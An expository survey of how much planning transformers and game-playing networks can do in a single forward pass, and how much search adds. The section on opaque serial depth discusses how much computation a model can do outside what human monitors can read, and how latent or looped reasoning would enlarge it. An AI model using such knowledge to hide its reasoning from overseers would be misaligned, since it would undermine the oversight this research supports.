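Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, used circuit depth to bound what a transformer can compute in one forward pass. They assumed that for an input of $n$ tokens, every number inside the network has on the order of $\log n$ bits, which is enough to point to any position in the input but not to pack a long input into one number. They proved that a circuit of *threshold gates* can simulate such a transformer. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. The circuit's depth stays constant as the input gets longer,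 and its size grows at most polynomially in $n$. The problems that such circuits can solve make up the class TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal list problems that lie outside this class, at least for large inputs, such as solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Most of the list depends on unproved assumptions. Nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, or even smaller than NP, where an algorithm only has to check a proposed solution that quickly. Nearly all computer scientists believe both. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out that any problem outside TC⁰ would give a limit on transformers. It leaves open whether its own problem, which involves deep trees of prerequisite concepts,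 is outside TC⁰.

Planning is also on the list, and the proof that it belongs there needs no such assumption. In its general form, a planning problem consists of facts and actions that change them, and a short description can require an extremely long plan. A method that solves every such problem provably needs more memory than any problem in TC⁰ requires.

"The Parallelism Tradeoff" takes its name from a wider conjecture. Training at large scale relies on parallel hardware, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect any architecture as parallel as the transformer to have similar limits. They also suggest, without evidence, that these limits might help learning by narrowing what a network can learn. Their bound covers a single pass that gives a single answer, so it doesn't apply to a model that writes text and reads it back.

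### Planning backwards and planning by halves

General planning problems are extreme. A milder kind, the *Markov decision process*, lists all its states. In each state the agent picks an action, which earns a reward and leads to other states with known probabilities. Dynamic programming, the standard way to find the best policy, starts at the last stage and works backwards:

$$V_h(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') \Big].$$

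Here $V_h(s)$ is the best expected total reward from state $s$ at stage $h$ onwards, $r$ is the reward and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. The calculation takes polynomial time, so the problem is in the complexity class P, but computing the values for each stage requires the values for the stage after it.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that this waiting is probably unavoidable. They proved that finding the best policy is complete for P, which means that every problem in P can take the form of a planning problem. A highly parallel method for planning would therefore work for everything in P, and few computer scientists think such a method exists.

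They also proved that the picture changes when every action has a certain result. Deterministic planning runs very fast in parallel, and *path doubling* is an easy way to see why. Let $R_k(i,j)$ be true if a path of at most $k$ steps leads from state $i$ to state $j$. A path of up to $2k$ steps has some halfway state $m$, so

$$R_{2k}(i,j) = \text{there is an } m \text{ with } R_k(i,m) \text{ and } R_k(m,j).$$

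$R_1$ is the list of single steps. The first round of doubling finds all paths of up to 2 steps and the second finds all paths of up to 4, so after six rounds the table shows whether a path of up to 64 steps exists. If the table stores the best total reward for each pair instead of true or false, the same procedure finds the best plan.

Path doubling reduces depth by increasing width. With 1,000 states there are a million pairs, and each round checks 1,000 halfway states for each pair, which makes a billion checks per round. With gates that take two inputs, a round is 11 gates deep, one to check each halfway state and ten to combine the 1,000 results. Six rounds are 66 gates deep, while extending the paths one step at a time would take about 700. An ordinary search program would visit each state at most once and do far less work in total.

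This division into halves doesn't work when actions have uncertain results. In a deterministic problem, a single number summarizes the best way to get from $i$ to $m$, so the agent can work out both halves of the plan at once. With uncertain results, a plan for the first half leads to a range of halfway states, and the agent can't tell which range is best until it has worked out the second half, which determines what each state is worth. Without a shortcut for such problems, a 60-layer network that used one layer per stage could plan 60 stages ahead. With doubling, six layers would be enough for a deterministic problem of that length, if they were wide enough.

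Chess involves no chance, but the opponent causes the same difficulty, because neither player alone can choose the halfway position. A table of pairs of positions would also be too large to build, since Shannon estimated that chess has 10^43 positions.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also considered the case where the agent sees only part of the current state. They concluded that an efficient program for following the best policy most likely doesn't exist, even after any amount of computation in advance. If so, then for some problems of this kind, no amount of training could produce a policy that is both quick and optimal.

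### Counting the steps in real models

A class like TC⁰ describes how depth grows but doesn't give a number for any particular model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind calculated such numbers in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They wanted to know how much a language model can reason without writing anything down, because people can monitor only what it writes.

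*Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest computation between two points that people can read. For an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens. If $f$ is the function that the network computes between them, then

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ runs over all circuits that compute $f$ and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Each gate adds, multiplies or compares two numbers, or applies a simple function to one. The limit on size rules out a giant lookup table, which can compute any function at low depth.

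Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the depth of one circuit that computes the same function, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Their example network has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The second takes four steps, because it also has to add four numbers in pairs, which requires two rounds. The output takes three because it has no ReLU, so the total depth is nine.

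For a transformer with $L$ layers, $T$ tokens of text and $D$ numbers in each activation vector, the depth is at most

$$O\big(L\,(\log T + \log D)\big).$$

The bound on the depth of one forward pass grows in proportion to the number of layers, but only very slowly with the length of the text or the width of the network. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ steps for a text of $T$ tokens, which comes to 11,662 at the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps. The bound for the 1B version is 4,490, so the 27B model has 27 times the parameters but a bound only 2.6 times as high. A model with more parameters can even have a lower bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but 4,096 for a model with 91 billion parameters that uses only some of them for each token.

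The bound of 11,662 steps doesn't mean that Gemma can search 11,662 moves deep. Each step is a single arithmetic operation, often an addition inside a matrix multiplication, and the architecture fixes the order of the operations. The bound also doesn't show how much of that depth the trained model uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cautiously conclude from the 1987 theorem that a network of limited depth would have trouble doing much planning in one pass.

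The limit depends on the architecture, and some designs remove it.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent layers, which pass information from token to token | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Continuous latent reasoning for $T_{\text{cot}}$ steps | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Memory that stores unreadable activations | no limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

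In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of choosing a word. If people can't read those activations, a thousand such steps make the unreadable computation a thousand times deeper. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, the bound on that depth would rise from under 12,000 to nearly 12 million.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave partly to judgment. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule that developers could apply before training starts. A point counts as readable if the model produces text there, if training on human-made material gave that text its meaning, and if later changes to the design have not turned it into a code for something else. Ordinary further training doesn't affect the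 count, even if it makes the text hard to understand. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and text length $S$, they get a depth of roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, this gives 5,160. The number isn't comparable with the one for Gemma, because the gates here can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers.

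By this measure, no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Less is public about closed models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. They also mention reports that it may loop, running the same layers several times for each token. Looping multiplies depth by the number of repetitions.

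A high count doesn't necessarily mean a lot of reasoning. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because of long chains of very small calculations. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition.

### Simple rules, complicated policies

The 1987 formulation of a Markov decision process includes a list of states. Chess and robot control are defined by short rules that generate far more states than anyone could list. A planner can store the rules and work out their consequences when needed, whereas an amortized policy has to store the results. Three papers compare how complex the two are.

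*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) describes an environment whose state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. The agent looks about $H$ steps ahead and has two actions. Action 0 doubles the number and drops the integer part, which moves every digit one place to the left. Action 1 does the same and then adds $2^{-H}$, which flips the digit in place $H$ (ignoring carries). At each step the reward is the current state's first digit after the point, minus a small penalty if the agent takes action 1.

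Suppose $H$ is 4 and the state is 0.10110. Action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 to 0.0111. Only the fourth digit differs, and it doesn't affect the reward until three more shifts bring it to the front. The goal is for 1s to arrive there. The current fifth digit is about to move into fourth place, so the best policy is to take action 1 if that digit is 0 and action 0 if it is 1.

For each action, the next state is a piecewise linear function of the current state with at most three pieces. The policy is much more complex than these rules. The fifth digit changes every 1/32, so the best action alternates over 32 intervals. In general there are $2^{H+1}$ intervals, or about two million when $H$ is 20. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of $d$ neurons can produce at most $d + 1$ linear pieces, so it would need about two million neurons to represent the policy.

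Settling for a good policy instead of the best one doesn't help much. Dong and colleagues proved that any policy earning at least 92% of the best possible reward still needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with $H$. Extra layers help, since a network with $H$ layers can have up to $(d+1)^H$ pieces and can compute one step per layer. But Dong and colleagues found networks with this kind of structure hard to optimize, even in a toy environment.

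Search can reduce how much the network has to store. If the agent searches $k$ steps ahead using the rules and then consults a learned value function, that function needs only $2^{H-k+1}$ pieces. With $H$ at 20, searching ten steps ahead reduces about two million pieces to 2,048, but a simple search has to try 1,024 sequences of actions. Each additional step of search halves the number of pieces and doubles the number of sequences, so their product is always $2^{H+1}$.

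This is an invented environment, but Dong and colleagues also generated 1,000 at random, with rules of at most four pieces. The best policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6% of them. When they used a generator that favored more uneven rules, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of environments. In one such environment, the best policy had 765 pieces, and a standard model-free method failed to find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden neurons and a million training episodes. A three-step search using the learned values came close to the best reward. Dong and colleagues blame the network's limited capacity, but a network of that size could easily represent a policy of 765 pieces, so the learning method may also have contributed to the failure.

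*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) measures complexity by circuits instead of straight pieces. In its simplest example, the state is a row of bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward when every bit is 0. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward only if that number is even. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with constant depth and polynomial size can compute the effect of each action and the reward, but they can't compute the value of a state because they can't determine whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

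We can infer little about neural networks from that gap, because a threshold gate can count, and a few layers of them can tell odd from even. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) makes this objection to the larger family of environments that Zhu and colleagues study. The example also has an easy policy, since an agent that flips two 1s at every step reaches the reward whenever it is reachable.

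Feng and Zhong built a harder environment out of logical formulas. The agent sees a formula with $n$ variables and first decides whether to give up, which earns 0.5 at the end. If it continues, it sets the variables one by one, and earns 1 if the formula is true and nothing otherwise. Checking the formula under a given setting takes only a few layers, so the rules are simple. But the first decision requires knowing whether any setting makes the formula true, which is one of the hardest problems in NP. If TC⁰ is smaller than NP, no network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can always make that decision correctly.

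Even with the rules, an explicit search planner would need more than polynomial time in this environment in the worst case, unless P equals NP. But the planner has a short description and gives the right answer if it runs for long enough, and no network with a fixed number of layers can do both.

In another example from the same paper, the agent sees a circuit and earns a reward if the circuit outputs 1. Each action evaluates one gate. An optimal policy only has to pick a gate whose inputs are ready, which is easy, but the value of the starting state is the output of the whole circuit, and computing that output is P-complete. An agent can therefore act optimally with a simple policy without being able to predict the outcome.

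Both groups looked for the same pattern in simulated robots. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks on five robot tasks and found that the value function was much harder to approximate than the rules. Feng and Zhong did the same on four tasks and found that the policy was harder to approximate than the rules but easier than the value function. However, Dong and colleagues report finding no realistic environment whose value function was too complex for a sufficiently large network. In several demanding robot tasks, adding search made learning faster but did not improve the final result.

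### What a network can represent and what it learns

The circuit theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, and they require a correct answer in every case. A chessboard always has 64 squares, so the theorems don't rule out a network of some fixed size that plays perfectly, and they don't apply to one that only plays well in most positions. They also don't establish what a network will learn in training, since one with enough layers for an algorithm might still never learn it.

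Graph search is a good test because path doubling shows that a few layers can do a lot of it. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the next node on a path from a start to a goal in a network of one-way links. A language model that reasons in writing also faces this task, since it may have to look ahead to avoid writing a wrong next step.

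"Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search" trained a six-layer transformer on 883 million examples of finding a path through a graph of up to 41 vertices. When the examples came from ordinary random graphs, the goal was usually only a step or two away, and the model did badly on longer searches. When every search length was equally common and shortcuts didn't work, it became nearly perfect. For each vertex, the model stored the set of vertices within reach, and each layer merged these sets into larger ones. This is essentially path doubling, which could in principle cover 64 steps in six layers, but a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle only 13 and 14 beyond that.

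Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't solve the problem. Letting the model write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but the model still struggled with larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training would not give future transformers a robust ability to search. Later experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which graphs the model trains on.

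*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) compared grids with sets of separate chains. Transformers learned almost perfectly whether two points of a grid are connected, but did not generalize on the chains. The paper's tentative explanation is that a network can place the points of a grid in a simple space, like coordinates on a map, and read the answer off their positions, while separate chains have no such layout. If that is right, a good learned representation made search unnecessary on the grids.

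Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found a different reason for failure on chains. They studied a simplified transformer in which each layer can combine three stretches of path, which triples the reach instead of doubling it. They proved that $L$ layers can handle every graph in which connected points are at most $3^L$ steps apart (9 steps for two layers, 27 for three), and that this is the limit if the weights are not negative.

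Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random graphs with 20 points were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but failed almost completely on two separate chains of ten points each. No path in those chains is longer than 9 steps, so by the theorem two layers should have been enough. More layers and different training settings didn't help.

The cause was the training data, in which many of the random graphs contained connected points more than 9 steps apart. The search algorithm gets those cases wrong because it runs out of layers before it finds the path. A crude rule does better: answer "connected" if both points have many links. Ye and colleagues proved for their simplified model that training strengthens the algorithm when the model has enough layers for most cases, and strengthens the crude rule when too many cases need more. When they removed the graphs that were too deep,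 both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned the algorithm.

The fixed number of layers therefore matters for more than which computations fit. A search that fits in the pass needs no extra computation at runtime, but training on problems too deep for the pass can still lead a network to learn heuristics, even for problems it could have solved by searching. Ye and colleagues could sort their small graphs by depth in advance. Text and game records contain problems of every depth, and developers have no comparable way to sort them, although some agents trained on games have still developed planning circuits.

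## How strong game-playing networks are with search switched off

Board games offer a direct way to measure how much a network can do in one pass. The leading neural chess and Go programs combine a network with a separate search routine, so researchers can test the same network with search on and off and compare the ratings.

### How AlphaZero turns search into a policy

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, using a training loop from the Go program AlphaGo Zero. In that loop, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.), a network takes a position $s$ and outputs $(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $p$ gives a probability for every move and $v$ estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

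To choose a move, the program runs MCTS as a series of simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree, choosing at every step the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, $P$ is the probability the network gave it, $N$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $c$ is a constant. $Q$ favors moves that have turned out well so far, and the rest of the formula adds a bonus for moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

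Suppose $c$ is 1.5 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has a network probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.30. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 5 visits and an average of 0.25. A scores 0.30 + 0.11 = 0.41 and B scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so the next simulation tries B even though its average is slightly lower. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the average of every move along the path.

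AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training. The visit counts then give a new set of move probabilities,

$$\pi_a = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the most visited move. If the network gave A 60% but the search spent only 200 of its 1,600 simulations there and 1,200 on B, then with $\tau = 1$ the new probabilities are 12.5% for A and 75% for B. The program picks its move from $\pi$ and plays the game to the end, which gives a result $z$ of 1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

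$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + k\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The squared term moves the value estimate toward the actual result, and the last term is weight decay. The sum moves the network's probabilities toward those of the search, so in the example B's probability rises from 10% toward 75%. The next search starts from these improved probabilities and can use its simulations to explore what happens after B or to look for a better move.

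This is amortization by the regression-based method Amos described, with MCTS as the slow solver. Each set of visit counts takes 1,600 simulations to produce, and the trained policy approximates it in one pass. MCTS improves whenever the network does, so the policy has a better target in each round. Silver and colleagues describe training as projecting the search's policy back into the functions the network can represent. The amortization gap is whatever one pass can't reproduce of the search's choices.

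Ladders, forced capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn about Go. AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. This delay suggests that ladders are hard to compress into a network. Judging a ladder normally means following it stone by stone, which might well be difficult for a network with a fixed number of layers, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

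### What search still adds

After 40 days of training and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The same network without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program, though a rate that low can't be checked directly.

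The network alone was still a very strong player. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, ran its search on 176 graphics processors and had a rating of 3,144 in the same tournament. The later network, using a single evaluation per move, would be expected to score about 37% against it.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made the equivalent comparison for chess and also tried to train a network to imitate a conventional search engine. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They released the data as ChessBench and used it to train transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict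 Stockfish's estimates.

Ruoss and colleagues' network plays by scoring every legal move and picking the one with the best predicted result. It can't simply have memorized the answers, because only 14.7% of the positions in a test set of ordinary games also appeared in training, and most of these were from the opening. The researchers then held a tournament between their models and several versions of AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish.

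| Program | Policy alone | Value lookup | 400 MCTS simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| 270M transformer | – | 2299 | – |

Leela's policy is 566 points below Leela with 400 simulations. The expected score at that difference is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{566/400}} \approx 0.037,$$

or about 4%. For AlphaZero the difference is 693 points, which gives about 2%. Stockfish reached 2711 with the time limit used for the labels, so the transformer recovered much of the engine's strength but remained 412 points behind its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect distillation was out of reach for their method, and did not know whether larger networks would close the gap.

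They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. A small model solved 79.5% of a set of chess puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16, and 79.5% with 32. If these networks used their layers to search further ahead, one might expect the deepest to do best. But the deeper networks were also narrower, so the experiment doesn't show that more layers would be useless at full width.

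Four hundred simulations is a small search for a chess engine. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a network of only 6.3 million parameters with AlphaZero's loop for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, at a rental cost of $43.20. Braun then rated the network against Stockfish 13 over a much wider range of search sizes.

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
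|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Half of the gain came from the first 100 simulations. The gains shrank quickly after that, although the last tenfold increase still added 137 points. The larger searches explored several branches in parallel to save time, which may have made them slightly less efficient. These ratings use a different scale from those in the ChessBench tournament, so only the differences within each table are meaningful.

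### Better networks, with and without search

The 2024 ratings are no longer the best for play without search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer around the geometry of the board. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adjusts how strongly squares influence each other according to the position, so that a rook's square can connect to the squares the rook could reach. They trained a 191-million-parameter version on games Leela played against itself with search. To compare it with the earlier models, they fixed the rating of the 270M transformer at its 2024 value of 2299.

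| Network and way of choosing | Elo | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy alone | 2374 | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, value lookup | 2466 | 152 |
| Older Leela network, policy alone | 2096 | 12.5 |
| Older Leela network, value lookup | 2168 | 249 |
| 270M transformer, value lookup | 2299 | 427 |

Chessformer's policy played better than the 270M transformer while using less than a fiftieth of the computation. Each rating is uncertain by about 37 points, so the size of the lead is unclear. Much of the apparent limit on single-pass play in 2024 therefore came from a particular design and its training data.

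Better networks also make search stronger. When Monroe and colleagues replaced the older network in the full Leela engine with Chessformer, the engine gained more than 100 points, and versions of Leela with Chessformer networks beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. The policy alone had improved by 278 points, so in this case the gain was smaller with search. This fits the diminishing returns in Braun's results, since search can correct some of a weaker network's mistakes.

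In *CHSM8*, Badanin (October 2026) rated a range of public chess models, most of them over 1,000 games against a weakened version of Stockfish. One of them, ChessLFM, is a 231-million-parameter language model trained on Stockfish's evaluations. It was rated 1687 from a single pass and 2001 with its own three-ply search. The search added about 310 points but increased the time per move about 30-fold, from 24 to 759 milliseconds.

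Using a stronger network would have been a better choice than spending that much extra time on search. The smallest ChessBench transformer, with 9 million parameters, reached 2403 in the same comparison at 8 milliseconds per move. One of Badanin's own networks, which learned from human games and doesn't search, scored 57.5% in games against ChessLFM with search. Whether search is worthwhile therefore depends on what else the developer could do with the computation, including training a stronger policy.

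### What the ratings measure

Ruoss and colleagues reported a rating of 2895 for their largest transformer in fast games against people on Lichess, which is in the grandmaster range. The claim that a network can play chess at grandmaster level without search still needs several qualifications.

The network used more than one pass to choose each move, because value lookup is a one-ply search that takes about 30 evaluations in a typical position. In the ChessBench tournament, this search added 126 points to Leela's policy and 215 to AlphaZero's, between a fifth and a third of the total gain from 400 simulations.

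Ruoss and colleagues trained small models to output a move directly, and these solved 65.7% of the puzzles, compared with 83.3% for models that scored every move. Part of the difference came from the data, because each position provides only one best move but about 30 move scores. Chessformer's policy is a cleaner example of choosing a move in one pass, and its rating of 2374 is a better figure to quote for this kind of play than 2895.

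The transformer's 2895 rating came from games against people. Against other programs on Lichess, it was rated 2299, almost 600 points lower. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons: people resign lost games that a program would play on, the two groups rarely meet and so have ratings on different scales, and programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably. Badanin's comparison rated the same network at 2505 and the 136M version at 2584, the reverse of their order in the 2024 tournament. Both networks won nearly every game against the weakened Stockfish, so the 79-point difference corresponded to scoring about 97% instead of 95%.

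A search engine also helped the network finish some won games. The network's value estimates could not distinguish a quick win from a slow one, so in winning positions it sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, the program used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" to "grandmaster" for networks of this kind. They point out that nearly all the evidence from human opponents comes from fast online games, and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls used in serious tournaments. People can search more in slow games, but a network that chooses each move in a single pass gains nothing from the extra time.

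### Puzzles and whole games

A network without search can solve chess puzzles nearly as well as a searching program and still be clearly weaker over a whole game. Puzzles seem like a good test of planning because the player has to find a winning sequence. On the ChessBench puzzles, the 270M transformer solved 95.4% and AlphaZero with 400 simulations solved 95.6%. In the tournament, however, AlphaZero was rated 171 Elo points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of 73% against the transformer.

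Miłosz and colleagues, who tried to improve Chessformer's play without search, argue that training a network to imitate a search prepares it poorly for playing without one. Visit counts record how often the search explored each move, and the most explored move isn't always the best one for a player that can't search. The training games also contain positions that strong players reach using search, and a weaker policy playing without it will reach different ones.

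Their remedy was reinforcement learning with no search at any stage. The network played against itself, using one forward pass per move, and training raised the probability of moves that led to a better position than the network had predicted. A penalty kept the network from abandoning other moves that the original Chessformer had rated highly. Without such a penalty, the network played one opening line almost exclusively.

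After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 16.6 ± 8.3 rating points, and it scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original network. Miłosz and colleagues caution that this was the highest of many results, so luck probably accounts for some of the gain. They also trained a version directly on puzzle solutions. It solved 96.8% of new puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its rating fell by 258 points and it scored only about 20% against the original network.

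The puzzle-trained network had learned to find a winning tactic in positions that contained one. Most positions in a game don't, and its training included none of those. Millidge's account of amortized optimization predicts this dependence on the training distribution. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor substitute for ratings for judging whether a policy has replaced search.

The original Chessformer solved fewer puzzles as the forced mates got longer. It solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer mates require more correct moves, which would lower the scores even if every move were equally hard. A rough correction is to treat a mate in five as one good move followed by a mate in four. Dividing 58.0 by 77.2 then gives a success rate of about 75% for the first move, against 83% for a mate in four and 99% for a mate in two. The network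 therefore gets worse as the win becomes more distant, but without the abrupt drop one would expect if it could look only a fixed number of moves ahead.

Self-play training raised the score on mates in four to about 81%, mostly by correcting near misses. In 71% of the positions where the original network chose a wrong move, the winning move was its second choice. But of 390 positions where it had given the winning move a probability below 5%, the two best-performing training methods corrected none. A policy that learns by sampling its own moves will rarely try a move to which it gives such a low probability. MCTS is more likely to find the move because the bonus for a move it has rarely explored grows as the search continues, and the search can reveal why the move works before the program has to play it.

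### Exchanging training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training can replace a given amount of search, and vice versa, in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models of different sizes, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved copies at many points in training. To measure the trade-off, he tested models for the 9×9 board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

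For each tenfold increase in training computation, a model could reach the same rating with about one fifteenth of the computation at play. If $T$ is the computation spent on training and $S$ the computation spent on each move, then at constant strength

$$S \propto T^{-\log_{10} 15} \approx T^{-1.18}.$$

At this rate, removing a 512-position search without losing strength takes about 200 times as much training. More training can't reduce the search any further, because a model can't search fewer than one position.

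The formula for the break-even point shows when the additional training is worthwhile. Increasing the training cost from $C$ to $10C$ costs another $9C$ and saves fourteen fifteenths of the search cost $s$ on each move, so the training has paid for itself after

$$N^* = \frac{9C}{(14/15)\,s} \approx 9.6\,\frac{C}{s}$$

moves. With the earlier figures of a billion evaluations for training and 10,000 per search, that is about 960,000 moves, or 24,000 games. A popular online program would reach this quickly, but for a single match it would be far cheaper to search.

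Jones had expected computation during play to be much more effective than computation during training, and was surprised that one could be traded for the other so evenly. His explanation is that a search only has to improve one decision, while training has to improve decisions across the whole range of positions.

The exchange rate between training and search comes from a small game in which the best models played perfectly, and there is no reason to expect exactly the same number in other games. Jones also found that each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points until play was nearly perfect. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites later work with similar results for training in Connect Four and Pentago, but those results don't establish the exchange rate with search in either game.

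Braun's experiments suggest that a reasonable amount of search can't always make up for a weaker network. He trained a second network, 13 times smaller, to imitate the first. With 100,000 simulations per move, the smaller network reached 2,873, slightly below the 2,925 that the larger one reached with 1,000. Each evaluation takes less compute with the smaller network, but not by enough to offset running 100 times as many.

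### Where planning does its work

The strongest chess policies get much of their skill from search, even when they play without it. Stockfish produced the ChessBench labels by searching, and Leela ran about 600 simulations per move in the games used to train Chessformer. Even models trained only on human games imitate players who look ahead. These policies show that a network can store much of what a search finds, but not that training would have discovered the same moves without search.

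*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated the contributions of search in training and in play. The experiments used MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own world model instead of receiving the rules. MuZero can use search to provide targets for the policy to learn, to choose the moves that generate training data, and to choose moves after training. Hamrick and colleagues switched these three uses on and off in eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, 9×9 Go and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

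A version that looked only one step ahead to produce its learning targets, and acted from its policy, reached a median of 46.7%. Deeper search for the targets raised this to 68.5%. Using search only to choose actions during training gave almost as much, 66.7%, because better actions led the agent to more useful experience. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning helps most while the agent is learning. An agent may therefore need much less search to use a skill than to learn it.

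Planning two steps ahead worked surprisingly well even in Go, and simple searches did as well as complex ones except in the tasks that demanded the most reasoning. In new mazes, planning could compensate for small differences from the training mazes if the world model was good enough, but it didn't produce strong generalization by itself. A search that relies on a learned model and a learned value function still depends on the training distribution through both, so it lacks some of the flexibility of an ideal direct optimizer.

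Games with hidden information show that search isn't always necessary in training either. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges an army and must identify the opponent's pieces. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the number of possible game states at about 10^535. Searching such a game is harder than searching chess because the player doesn't know which position the game is in, and the value of a move can depend on what the opponent believes.

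DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, learned by a model-free method and chooses its actions with a neural network. It reached third place on Gravon, an online Stratego site, and won nearly all its games against earlier programs. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the former world champion Vincent de Boer writes that he had never seen a program come close to beating an experienced human player, and that he expects DeepNash would do very well at the world championship. These results show how strong a policy can be in Stratego, but they don't measure how much stronger DeepNash would be with search.

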